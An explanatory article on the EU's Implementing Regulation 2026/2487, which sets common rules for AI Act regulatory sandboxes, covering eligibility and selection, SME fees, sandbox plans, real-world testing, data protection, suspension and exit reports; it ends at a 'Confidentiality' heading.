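# The EU's common rules for AI regulatory sandboxes: Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487

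## What is an AI regulatory sandbox, and how did the EU's common rules come about?

An AI regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of an innovative AI system for a limited time, before the system goes on the market. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027. It also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set common rules, to avoid 27 different national schemes. The Commission adopted those rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. They appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 11 November, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation.

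An EU regulation enters into force on the date set in its text or, if the text sets none, on the twentieth day after publication. Under that default, the sandbox regulation would have been in force since 1 December 2026.

### What a sandbox is for

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024, though many of its provisions start to apply later. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the first legal framework on AI. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment,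 which shows whether it meets the Act's requirements on, for example, risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A prospective provider intends to do so.

These categories can be hard to apply to an actual product. Suppose a start-up has written software that sorts job applications for employers. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm has to judge for itself whether its software qualifies for this exemption. A mistake could mean paying for an unnecessary assessment or selling an unlawful product. In a sandbox, the firm can ask a public authority while it can still change the design. *AI regulatory sandboxes*,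 a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes how businesses bring new and complex legal questions to the authorities, who guide them towards compliance with the AI Act and other law before launch.

The Commission set out the purpose of the sandboxes in the regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU act. Recitals guide the act's interpretation but impose no duties of their own. Recital 3, in the text Europalov reproduces, lists legal certainty for innovators, help with compliance, and faster access to the market, especially for SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups). Regulators are also supposed to learn from the sandboxes. When several firms struggle with the same requirement, the authority learns where guidance is missing. It also sees new uses of AI before they reach the public.

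Recital 3 also narrows the purpose of sandboxes, since participation should focus on issues that may raise legal uncertainty. A firm that knows its obligations and only wants a place to test is therefore a weak candidate, even though recital 18 encourages authorities to offer testing facilities or refer participants to them.

A competent authority, a public body given this task under the AI Act, sets up and supervises a sandbox. Several countries may run a sandbox jointly, and authorities may add further ones for a region, a city or an industry. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, may open one for them. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees parts of the AI Act, may open one at EU level. Sandboxes can be physical, digital or hybrid, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.

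Recital 4, which has no counterpart in the draft of December 2025, classes guidance, supervision and support for conformity assessment as typically "non-economic activities", to the extent that they amount to an exercise of public powers. This matters because EU law restricts state aid, meaning public money that favours particular companies. Free advice that a regulator gives in its public role is normally outside those restrictions, but the state aid rules still apply to any services of an economic nature that a sandbox provides.

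### Supervised testing, without a general exemption

The regulatory sandbox comes from finance. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology firms, and its tools included waivers of the authority's own rules. Many people still associate the word with a temporary exemption from regulation, and some sandboxes do offer one. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, had agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. Those sandboxes can offer temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

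An AI Act sandbox offers supervised testing and guidance. Under Article 2(5) of the European Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), participants remain responsible for complying with EU law that the sandbox does not supervise. If a project deals only with the AI Act, the participant gets no relief from consumer law or medical device law.

Article 57(12) of the AI Act protects participants from fines for infringing the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for any damage their testing causes to other people. Completing a project also does not give them permission to sell, and Recital 20 of the adopted regulation rules out treating participation or exit as official approval.

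A broad exemption would in any case be less useful for AI than in finance. A bank needs a licence before it takes its first deposit, but Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts most development and testing until a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A firm still working in its own laboratory therefore has few duties under the Act that could be waived. Its difficulty is not knowing what the Act will require at launch, and guidance can help with that where a waiver could not.

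### The mandate in Articles 57 and 58

Under Article 57, each member state must ensure that its competent authorities establish at least one sandbox at national level, alone or with other countries. A country can also meet this duty by joining an existing sandbox that gives it equivalent coverage. Under Article 57(5), the sandbox must provide a controlled environment for developing, training, testing and validating innovative systems, and each project must follow a sandbox plan, in which the participant and the authority agree on the project's aims, conditions, timetable and safeguards. The Commission must build a single interface with all relevant information on the sandboxes, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes.

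Article 58 is the legal basis for the common rules. It obliges the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements "to avoid fragmentation across the Union", with common principles on these issues:

- eligibility and selection criteria;
- procedures for application, participation, monitoring, exit and termination, including the sandbox plan and the exit report (the authority's account of the project and its results);
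- the terms and conditions for participants;
- governance, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination at national and EU level.

The last item dates only from July 2026.

Article 58(2) sets out what the rules must ensure. Sandboxes must be open to any provider or prospective provider who meets transparent and fair criteria, and applicants must have an answer within three months. Access must be free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs. The time allowed in a sandbox must suit the project's complexity and scale. What participants learn must help them with conformity assessment. Procedures must be simple and much the same across the Union, and participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects in all other member states.

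The same paragraph obliges the Commission to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible in setting up and running their sandboxes. This is hard to reconcile with uniform procedures and uniform legal effects. A document from one country will mean less in another if every authority designs its own process, but if the Commission fixes every step, a small authority with three specialists has to follow the same process as a large one. The legislators left the Commission to balance the two aims.

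The Commission applied the regulation to all sandboxes under the AI Act, giving common interpretation and mutual recognition of results as its reasons (recital 5 of the adopted text). The regulation does not cover sandboxes under other EU laws.

### How an implementing act is made

The regulation is an implementing act, a binding act by which the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council pass the law itself, leave such detail to the Commission, and have the member states check its work.

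The AI Act requires the Commission to adopt the sandbox rules through the examination procedure. The Commission writes a draft and submits it to a committee of member state representatives, chaired by a Commission official. The committee votes by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If that majority supports the draft, the Commission adopts it. If that majority opposes it, the Commission cannot adopt it as it stands, and must amend it or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission may usually adopt the draft. The Parliament does not vote, but it can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft but need not withdraw it.

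The Commission issued the rules as a regulation, so they bind member states directly. Competent authorities must apply the published text itself, and applicants can invoke it before national courts. A directive would have required each national parliament to pass its own version. Each country still has to appoint its competent authority, and fund and staff it.

An implementing act cannot change the law it implements. The Commission could therefore adopt the detailed rules required by Article 58, but only the legislators could move the date by which sandboxes had to exist. The need to involve them affected the following year's timetable.

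### From the draft to the Official Journal

The Commission opened a public consultation on the draft on 2 December 2025, with a deadline of 30 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The Commission later extended the deadline to 13 January 2026, the date given in its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice. The draft's cover page described its contents as the preliminary views of the Commission's staff.

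Sandbox projects often involve personal data, and the Commission also consulted the EDPS, which replied with formal comments on 6 March (EDPS, 2026). The Commission's draft had left a blank for an opinion from both the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The adopted recitals mention only the EDPS.

Meanwhile, in November 2025, the Commission had proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

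The best-known change for sandboxes is to the deadline in Article 57(1), which gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a working national sandbox and now gives them until 2 August 2027. The legislators gave no separate reason for this in the recitals on sandboxes, but elsewhere in the preamble they pointed to delays in setting up national competent authorities, without which a country can hardly open a sandbox.

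They also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the original calendar, the sandboxes were due on the day the Annex III requirements were to start, too late for anyone to prepare in one. If its country meets the sandbox deadline, a provider of recruitment software now has at least four months between the sandbox opening and the requirements applying. That is still little time, because selection for the sandbox can take up to three months. Makers of regulated products have a full year.

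The legislators also added the word "governance" to the mandate in Article 58(1), along with the new point on data protection authorities and coordination. Under the rewritten Article 57(10), if a system in a sandbox processes personal data or raises matters that another authority supervises, the competent authority must involve the data protection authority or that other authority in supervising those aspects, within the limits of their respective powers. The amended Article 57(5) makes any plan for real-world testing part of the sandbox plan, so participants have one document to agree instead of two.

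The Commission thus had to finish its rules under a wider mandate than it had when it wrote the draft. The draft provided for "a competent data protection authority" to take part where a project uses personal data. As a result of the wider mandate, Recital 11 of the final text adds other authorities with responsibilities relevant to a project, including those that protect fundamental rights and those that provide access to data. Its wording is close to that of the new Article 57(10). The Commission also changed the deadline to 2 August 2027 and extended the rules to any sandbox the AI Office sets up.

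The Artificial Intelligence Committee, the committee of member states for the AI Act, supported the text, according to recital 26, which does not give the date of the vote. The Commission adopted the regulation on 10 November 2026, 100 days after the original deadline for national sandboxes. If the Omnibus had not postponed that deadline, member states would have had to open their sandboxes before the common rules existed. The new deadline gave them a little under nine months from publication to prepare.

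## Who can enter a sandbox, and what does it cost?

Any provider or prospective provider may apply to a sandbox, but meeting the entry conditions does not guarantee a place. The competent authority first checks whether the project is eligible, then weighs it against selection criteria, and must answer within three months. SMEs have priority and normally pay nothing. Article 3 of the European Commission's December 2025 draft sets out this procedure, and Article 2 covers fees. The recitals of the adopted regulation, which Europalov reproduces, follow the same outline but differ on several points, mostly on money and what authorities may consider.

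### The application and the eligibility tests

Under Article 3(1) of the draft, an applicant starts by filling in a form from the authority with details about themselves and the proposed project. Under Recital 13 of the adopted regulation, authorities should use the AI Board's common templates where these exist, so the forms should be similar across member states.

The draft sets two eligibility tests. First, the applicant must be a public or private provider or prospective provider, so a city that develops its own software for handling benefit claims can apply, as can a company. Second, the system must be new to the market, unless the provider is about to modify it substantially. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A firm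 that already sells software for sorting job applications could therefore enter a sandbox to rebuild it as a tool for ranking staff for promotion, but not just to find out whether the existing product is lawful.

Providers may apply together with deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) or other relevant third parties. The Commission took this rule from Article 58(2)(b) of the AI Act, whose current text appears in *Article 58*, a page run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Partnerships matter most to small developers. A start-up with recruitment software has no job applicants of its own, but an employer can contribute realistic applications and the staff who would have to oversee the system. The employer can apply alone only if it is also a provider, for instance because it commissioned the software and will put it into service under its own name.

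Some developers fall outside the scheme because of the product they work on. Section B of Annex I to the AI Act lists EU safety laws for products such as cars and aircraft. The Act's sandbox articles apply to high-risk AI in those products only to the extent that the EU has written the Act's high-risk requirements into the relevant product law, according to the amended Article 2(2) in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until that happens, a company developing an AI braking system for cars cannot rely on the AI Act for a sandbox place.

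### Choosing among eligible projects

Article 3(3) of the draft lists five selection criteria that authorities must consider at a minimum. The draft does not weight the criteria, so two authorities could rank the same applications differently without breaking the rules.

The first criterion is need, meaning that the applicant has a regulatory or practical problem that a sandbox would help with. Recital 14 of the adopted regulation gives as examples a legal requirement that is unclear, one that is hard for the applicant's type of system to meet, and the lack of a suitable place to test. A lack of testing facilities therefore helps an application, but recital 3 focuses on legal uncertainty, which suggests that it will seldom be enough alone.

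Authorities must also consider how much a project would add to their knowledge of the sector and the technology, and whether answers to its legal questions would help others in the sector develop and adopt AI (Recital 14). This favours applicants whose problems are shared by many other firms over those with unusual problems, even if the latter need more help.

The third criterion is the project's contribution to the public interest, societal benefit and EU policy. Recital 14 includes competitiveness and the benefit to the EU's AI ecosystem, so the criterion isn't limited to medical or environmental projects. Under recital 13 of the draft, authorities would have considered the competitiveness of the AI system itself. They may now ask what the project does for the wider economy rather than whether the product will beat its rivals.

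On innovation, the adopted text is much broader than the draft, which mentioned only new technology and new applications. A system can now count as innovative for any of these reasons:

- it uses new or improved technologies, methods, designs or architectures, at any stage of its life cycle, compared with the state of the art;
- it applies or adapts existing technology to a new field or use;
- it includes new measures for complying with the law, protecting fundamental rights or improving safety.

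A provider with a conventional model for sorting job applications could therefore qualify if it had a new way of detecting discrimination in the model's results. Most serious applicants will be able to cite something on this list, so the criterion will probably exclude few of them.

The remaining criterion in the draft was "the maturity and economic viability of the proposal". In its comments of March 2026, the EDPS objected to including economic viability, warning that authorities might find it complex or even impossible to assess and noting that the AI Act contains no such test. It asked the Commission to add clear and objective measures, such as specific performance indicators, if it wanted to keep the test.

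The practical objection is the stronger of the two. Article 58 tells the Commission to set selection criteria but does not list them, so a criterion need not already appear in the Act. But a competent authority employs people to judge compliance, and few of them will have experience judging business plans. The test could also work against young start-ups, which often have no revenue yet and which the Act is meant to favour. However, an authority with few places has reason to avoid a firm that may close before its product reaches the market.

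According to Recital 14 of the adopted regulation, authorities may weigh a proposal's maturity against their capacity and the other criteria. The recital does not mention economic viability. This is weak evidence that the Commission dropped the viability test, because the draft's recitals did not mention viability either, even though Article 3(3)(d) of the draft required authorities to consider it.

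#### Limited places and additional criteria

According to Recital 14, authorities may consider their own resources when they decide how many applicants to accept. This is realistic, because each project takes up specialists' time, but it is in tension with Article 58(2)(b) of the AI Act, which requires sandboxes to allow broad and equal access and "keep up with demand". An authority that turns away good projects year after year for lack of staff would struggle to show that it meets that standard.

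The words "at least" in the draft allowed authorities to add their own criteria, with no stated limit. Under recital 14, any addition should be reasonable, proportionate and justified by the sandbox's aims and by broader national strategies, and authorities should consider the goal of uniform criteria across the EU. For example, an authority running a health care sandbox could reasonably ask whether an applicant has a clinical partner, but a requirement to have headquarters in the host country would be much harder to defend.

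The EDPS had proposed adding two criteria to the common list. The first was the project's objectives and the scope of its activities. Under the draft, the parties would settle these only in the sandbox plan, after selection, and the EDPS feared that an authority might select a project and then discover that it did not fit the authority's priorities or resources. The second was whether other authorities, such as a data protection authority, would need to be involved. Neither is among the considerations in recital 14, but an authority could probably justify adding both, since they affect how much work a project will cause.

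#### Priority for strategic sectors

Recital 17 also allows authorities to focus on areas of strategic importance and areas where the rules are proving hard to apply, depending on their capacity and especially in a sandbox's early phase. Authorities would have chosen these areas annually under the draft, but the adopted recital uses "periodically", so a focus could last six months or two years.

The recital sets some limits on this freedom. It refers to "multiple" sectors, and authorities must still respect the aim of national coverage. A country could favour health and energy in its national sandbox for a period, but it could not limit that sandbox to health and still claim to offer broad access. It could also open a separate health sandbox.

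A sector focus affects selection but not eligibility, so an agriculture firm can still apply when health has priority. Its chance of admission depends on the number of places. It has a fair chance if there are twenty, but very little if there are three and a dozen good health projects apply. With so few places, an authority that keeps the same focus for years would in effect close the sandbox to other sectors.

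The EDPS questioned whether sector was the only useful way to divide sandboxes. It recommended adding sandboxes for particular technologies, ideally in combination with the sectoral approach. Its example was large language models, whose false statements and biases cause problems in many sectors. An authority that sees only sectoral projects may not recognize that these problems have a common cause. The Commission's adopted recitals still mention only sector-specific sandboxes.

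### The decision and the right of appeal

Article 58(2)(a) of the AI Act gives authorities three months from the application to decide. The draft set no starting point for this period, but it could not override the Act. If an authority accepts applications in rounds and keeps a round open for two months, it has only one month after the round closes to answer a firm that applied on the first day.

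Applicants can appeal a finding that they are ineligible or the outcome of the selection, as explained in Recital 15, which had no counterpart among the draft's recitals. The procedure should give applicants the right to be heard and to see their own file, and require the authority to give reasons. These guarantees match the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

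The duty to give reasons may be the most useful of them. An authority has wide discretion because the five criteria are unweighted and capacity is limited, and a court is unlikely to replace its ranking of projects. A rejected firm has a better chance on appeal if the authority ignored a criterion, applied an unannounced one, or gave no real explanation. National appeals can also take longer than a start-up can wait, so reapplying with a better proposal may be quicker.

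Under recital 15, appeals follow "Union or national legislation", whereas the draft article referred only to national law. National appeal rules do not govern the EDPS's decisions, so the difference matters for any sandbox it opens for the EU's institutions. The EDPS had asked the Commission to make clear that those institutions could appeal under EU law against EDPS selection decisions.

### Priority for SMEs, and for some small mid-caps

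The EU counts a company as an SME if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The figures include companies that control it or that it controls, so a 30-person subsidiary of a large group does not qualify.

Under recital 16, SMEs get priority access if they have a registered office or branch in the EU and their applications meet the eligibility and selection criteria. The Commission gives them priority because they have few administrative resources for working out what the AI Act requires. An SME can still be rejected if its project falls outside the sandbox's purpose, because priority does not lower the standard for admission.

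How priority works between two good projects is less clear. Authorities weigh the selection criteria without a pass mark, so it is hard to say when an SME has "met" them. One authority might admit every suitable SME before it looks at larger firms, while another might use priority only to break ties. The recital seems to favour the first reading, since a tie-break would rarely make a difference, but it contains no quota or ranking method.

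A small mid-cap enterprise is too large to count as an SME but has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. The Digital Omnibus on AI gave these companies priority only in the sandbox that the AI Office may set up at EU level. That sandbox is limited to systems that the AI Office supervises, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. A 400-person company that builds recruitment software on another firm's model would normally have to use a national sandbox, where it has no priority over a multinational. Even in the AI Office's sandbox, small mid-caps have no right to free access, because Article 58(2)(d) of the AI Act gives that right only to SMEs.

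### Fees, exceptional costs and state aid

Free access for an SME means the authority does not charge for its guidance and supervision. The firm still pays its own developers and lawyers. If its system later needs an assessment by a notified body (an independent organisation designated for that work), the firm pays that fee too.

The authority can recover exceptional costs, which Article 2(2) of the draft described as costs beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. Neither the draft nor the adopted recitals gives examples, but a plausible one would be the cost of an outside laboratory that nobody had foreseen the project would need. The authority must recover such costs in a fair, transparent and proportionate way, and its invoice must show what the costs were, which services they covered and how the authority calculated them.

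Recital 9 also requires advance notice to SMEs, which is difficult to give for costs that are by definition unexpected. The draft required notice before participation began that such costs were possible, but this does not tell a firm how much it might have to pay. A cautious SME would ask for a cap in its terms of participation, or for a right to leave before the authority commits the money.

The Commission tightened the limit on fees for larger companies between draft and adoption. The draft let authorities charge a fee "proportionate to the costs incurred" and required them to publish a list of fees when applications opened. Under recital 10 of the adopted text, they may charge fees that equal the actual costs of the services, and the fees must be transparent and non-discriminatory. An authority therefore cannot use large participants to subsidise the free places. It must tell applicants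 the fee as early as possible, and at the latest before participation starts and once it has determined the services. This is later than under the draft, so a large company may have to apply without knowing the price.

Public authorities, bodies and agencies now pay on the same terms as SMEs. The draft left a gap because its fee rule covered "companies larger than SMEs". A public body such as a city council is not a company, and it would not usually count as an SME under the EU definition. The change affects only fees, and recital 16 does not give public bodies priority.

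The last change on money is the addition of references to state aid. Free guidance from a regulator is normally outside the state aid rules. But private companies also rent out computing power and test laboratories, so an authority that provides these below the market price may be giving the participant state aid. A fee that covers only costs may still be below the market price, because a private laboratory would add a profit margin.

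Recital 9 leaves member states free to use the exceptions in the state aid rules for SMEs. One of these, *de minimis* aid, allows a country to give a company up to €300,000 over three years without the Commission's approval. A government could use it to cover a start-up's exceptional costs.

### Three applicants for one sandbox

Suppose three providers apply to Portugal's national sandbox, each with unreleased software for sorting job applications. The first is an independent start-up in Porto with 30 employees. The second is a company in Munich with 5,000. The third is in Toronto and has no office or branch in the EU. The Munich company can apply because the draft's eligibility tests do not require an applicant to come from the host country.

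| | Start-up in Porto | Large company in Munich | Provider in Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priority | Yes, if it meets the selection criteria | No | No, even if it is an SME |
| Ordinary fee | None | Up to the authority's actual costs | Draft: a participation fee, whatever its size. Adopted recitals: none for an SME, otherwise up to actual costs |
| Exceptional costs | Possible, with notice | Possible, with notice | Possible, with notice |
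| Authorised representative | Not needed | Not needed | Needed under Article 2(4) of the draft |

The Canadian provider's representative must be someone who can be held responsible and liable for the provider's participation. The AI Act already obliges non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU before they sell there. The draft brought the expense of appointing one forward to the testing stage. A small firm may also struggle to find anyone willing to accept liability for an unfinished product.

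It is less certain whether the Canadian firm also owes a special fee. Article 2(4) of the draft required one from every provider without an EU office or branch, even a ten-person start-up. That was hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which makes access free for SMEs without specifying a location. The adopted recitals mention no separate fee. Recital 9 exempts SMEs without regard to location, whereas recital 16 requires an EU office or branch for priority. The draft's recitals did not mention the fee either, so its absence from the adopted recitals does not prove that the Commission deleted it. But if the fee did survive in the articles, a Canadian SME would have a good argument that it conflicts with the Act.

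Suppose the authority has two places and considers all three projects suitable. The start-up takes the first. The other two compete for the second on the selection criteria, and neither has formal priority. The Munich company may still have an advantage, because the authority can count a project's benefit to the EU's AI ecosystem in its favour. The Toronto firm could offset that by bringing a harder legal question, from which the authority would learn more. If all three applied on 1 September 2027, they might not hear the result until 1 December, the day before the high-risk requirements for recruitment software start to apply.

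## What happens in a sandbox, and what does a participant leave with?

A participant agrees a sandbox plan with the competent authority, then develops and tests its system under that plan. It leaves with an exit report and, if it asks for one, written proof of the activities it completed. The bodies that later check the system must take both documents positively into account, but neither is an approval. Articles 4 to 8 of the European Commission's December 2025 draft set out this procedure, and the adopted recitals reproduced by Europalov show some changes to it.

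### The sandbox plan

Suppose the Porto start-up with software for sorting job applications wins a place on 1 December 2027. It must then agree a plan with the authority "without undue delay", though the draft sets no number of days. Under Article 5(2) of the draft, the plan must contain at least:

- information about the applicant and the AI system;
- an estimated timeline with an end date;
- the project's objectives and the scope of its activities;
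- the legal requirements the project will examine, under the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law;
- whether the system processes personal data, and whether the data protection authority needs to take part;
- risk safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents, where the risks call for them;
- a plan for any testing in real-world conditions.

The list of legal requirements largely determines what the participant gets from the project. If the start-up lists human oversight but forgets data quality, it may leave without an official view on whether its training data were good enough.

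The AI Act goes further than the draft's list on two points. Its definition of a sandbox plan, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, also covers methodology. Since July 2026, Article 57(5) has required appropriate safeguards in every project, though an authority can keep them simple when the risks are low.

Under recital 19 of the adopted regulation, the plan should also specify the support that the authority and others will provide. A small firm has good reason to insist on this, because the plan would otherwise contain mostly the participant's commitments. The firm could, for example, ask for dates by which it will get answers.

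Both sides must agree to any change in the plan. They must also agree on the terms and conditions of participation before the project starts. The EDPS found the draft confusing here because it used "terms and conditions", "general terms and conditions" and "participation conditions and parameters" without explaining how they differed. The distinction matters because a participant that breaches the terms can be suspended and lose its protection from fines. A participant would be safest with a single signed document that lists everything it must do.

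The draft sets no maximum duration for a sandbox project. When deciding how long a project should last, authorities must consider their own capacity, the project's complexity, scale and needs, and how much of the conformity assessment or other obligations it covers. A project on one unclear definition might take weeks, while one that covers every high-risk requirement could take a year or more.

### Guidance and testing

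During the project, the authority helps the participant identify risks, especially to fundamental rights, health and safety, and test whether the participant's countermeasures work. The authority keeps secure records of the activities and can request further information it needs for supervision.

Much of the technical work may take place elsewhere, for example at the EU-supported Testing and Experimentation Facilities or at AI Factories, which provide computing power and other support. Notified bodies may also take part. The draft encouraged participants to hold a "parallel dialogue" with one, but the adopted text is more cautious. Under recital 18, a notified body's involvement must not compromise its tasks or its compliance with the AI Act. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent, so a notified body can learn about a system early but should not help design a system it will later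 assess.

#### Testing in real-world conditions

Laboratory tests can show how the start-up's software ranks old applications, but an employer has to try it on real vacancies to find out how recruiters will use the rankings. Article 58(4) of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's version, requires an authority considering such a test to agree its terms and safeguards with the participant. In this case, recruiters could record their own decision on each application before they see the software's ranking.

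The real-world testing plan describes the test's objectives, methods, location, duration, participants and monitoring. Providers can also test outside a sandbox under Article 60 of the Act, where the requirements include approval from the market surveillance authority and, normally, informed consent from the people involved. A sandbox has the advantage of letting the provider agree on safeguards with an authority that already knows the project.

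Other laws on testing continue to apply. A company that tests diagnostic software on patients must still follow the rules on clinical investigations of medical devices, and recital 21 of the regulation provides for involving the authority responsible for the product.

#### Products under Section B of Annex I

The limit on sandbox places for Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and trains, also applies to real-world testing. Recital 21 allows these products to be tested this way in a sandbox only to the extent that the EU has written the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the relevant product law. The draft set the same limit, but only through a cross-reference to Article 2(2) of the Act. The draft also obliged member states to enable such testing where it was essential for compliance, if necessary by opening public infrastructure such as roads, but the adopted recitals do not mention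 this obligation.

The limit now affects more companies, because the Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery from Section A, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B. According to recital 42 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adopts them, the maker of a factory robot with a high-risk AI safety component cannot rely on the AI Act for a sandbox place. If it adopts them only shortly before they apply, the company will have little time to use a sandbox.

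The Omnibus also added Article 60a, under which member states may allow real-world testing of Section B systems under a national framework. They must first notify the Commission of the framework. This could help a carmaker that needs a road test, but its availability depends on the country and it does not include the guidance a sandbox provides.

### Personal data

Job applications are personal data, so even in a sandbox the start-up must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, as soon as it starts using them. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

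Germany tried out the required cooperation with data protection authorities in a pilot project on implementing AI sandboxes. The project's three partners were the federal data protection commissioner, the network regulator and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse, according to Bundesnetzagentur, BfDI and HMD's *Abschlussbericht KI-Reallabor* (2026).

#### Reusing data under Article 59

Companies often want to train or test a system on data that someone collected for another reason. Article 59 of the AI Act allows this in a sandbox, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain areas: public safety and health, the environment, energy sustainability, transport and critical infrastructure, and public administration and services. The conditions include:

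- the developer needs the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements and cannot do so with anonymous or synthetic data;
- the data stay in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can access;
- the processing does not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned;
- the developer deletes the data when its participation or the retention period ends.

A hospital that develops software to detect cancer in old scans could qualify. The Porto start-up probably could not, because commercial recruitment is not on the list. If an employer offers the start-up 40,000 past applications, both the employer and the start-up need a justification under the GDPR.

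The start-up may have another option if it wants to check for discrimination by ethnicity or disability. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the Act, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and may not give other parties access to it. The article applies inside and outside sandboxes, but does not cover using the data for general training.

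#### What the EDPS asked for

In its March 2026 comments on the draft regulation, the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for the sandbox plan to specify how participants would process personal data, including the categories of data and the safeguards. The draft required the plan to cover only whether the project involved personal data and whether the data protection authority was needed. Recital 19 of the adopted regulation mentions risk safeguards in general but not categories of data.

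The EDPS also wanted a recital stating that participants still need a legal basis under data protection law. It pointed out that Article 59 covers only some public-interest systems and feared that countries would treat the rest differently. No adopted recital says this, but participants need a legal basis anyway because Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact apart from Articles 4a and 59. A reminder would still have helped small firms that might mistake admission for permission to use data.

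The third request was for authorities to consult one another. Article 77 of the Act allows bodies that protect fundamental rights to request documents on high-risk systems, but the EDPS found no explicit guidance on when a sandbox authority should consult them. It considered this especially important because a sandbox authority can suspend a project over risks to fundamental rights.

The Commission partly addressed this by adding other authorities to recital 11, so an equality body could advise on the recruitment software. However, the recital provides for their involvement only "as appropriate" and does not require consultation before a suspension.

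### Extension, suspension and termination

Under Article 8(1) of the draft, the participant and the authority can extend a project if they both agree and the extension is justified. They must decide at least 30 calendar days before the planned end. If the Porto project is due to end on 30 June 2028, they must decide by 31 May.

A start-up that discovers a serious fault on 10 June would have missed this deadline. The specific rule on extensions would probably take precedence even if the start-up argued that the end date is part of the plan, which can be updated at any time by agreement. Participants should therefore review their progress well before the last month.

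An authority can suspend just the testing or the whole participation, temporarily or permanently. Article 57(11) of the AI Act allows this where a project poses significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and no effective mitigation is possible. Under the draft, an authority could treat mitigation as impossible in any of these situations:

- the participant has breached the conditions in the sandbox plan;
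- the project has revealed significant risks that nobody can effectively mitigate;
- the participant has asked for the suspension and given reasons.

The breach ground fits poorly with the Act, because participants can fix many breaches. If an authority permanently excluded a firm for one late progress report, the firm could argue that mitigation was plainly possible. The draft said that authorities "may" suspend, so they could give a warning or a deadline instead.

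The draft had no separate procedure for termination. A project that the authority ends early is in effect permanently suspended. The draft required authorities to inform the AI Office of "such a termination" and the reasons for it, which left unclear whether they also had to report temporary suspensions. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify that authorities must report both. None of the adopted recitals deals with suspension, but Article 57(11) requires authorities to report suspension decisions without distinguishing between temporary and permanent ones, so it covers both.

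### The written proof and the exit report

When participation ends, the authority evaluates the project against the objectives in the plan. It then prepares up to two documents. Article 6 of the draft sets out their contents.

| | Written proof | Exit report |
|---|---|---|
| When the authority provides it | On the participant's request | After every completed participation |
| Contents | Activities successfully carried out, sector, legal requirements evaluated, and whether the project was completed | The same, plus the main legal issues and how they were resolved, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases |
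| Main purpose | Evidence for notified bodies and market surveillance authorities | Regulatory learning, though participants can also use it as evidence |
| Deadline in the draft | None | Two months after participation ends |

The written proof records the participant's activities but does not certify their results. It could confirm that the start-up tested its software for discrimination against older applicants without confirming that the software does not discriminate. The exit report is more informative but can be less flattering, because it includes serious incidents.

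For a project that ends on 30 June 2028, the exit report is due by 30 August. That could be too late for a medical device company, because the high-risk requirements for its products start to apply on 2 August. Such a company should plan to finish by the end of May, or ask for the written proof as soon as the project ends.

Under a new rule in Recital 22, an authority that publishes either document should use one or more official languages of the EU institutions, preferably including one that many providers from other countries understand. A Portuguese authority could publish only in Portuguese, but a Finnish start-up with the same legal question would then have to pay for a translation or rely on machine translation.

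### Confidentiality

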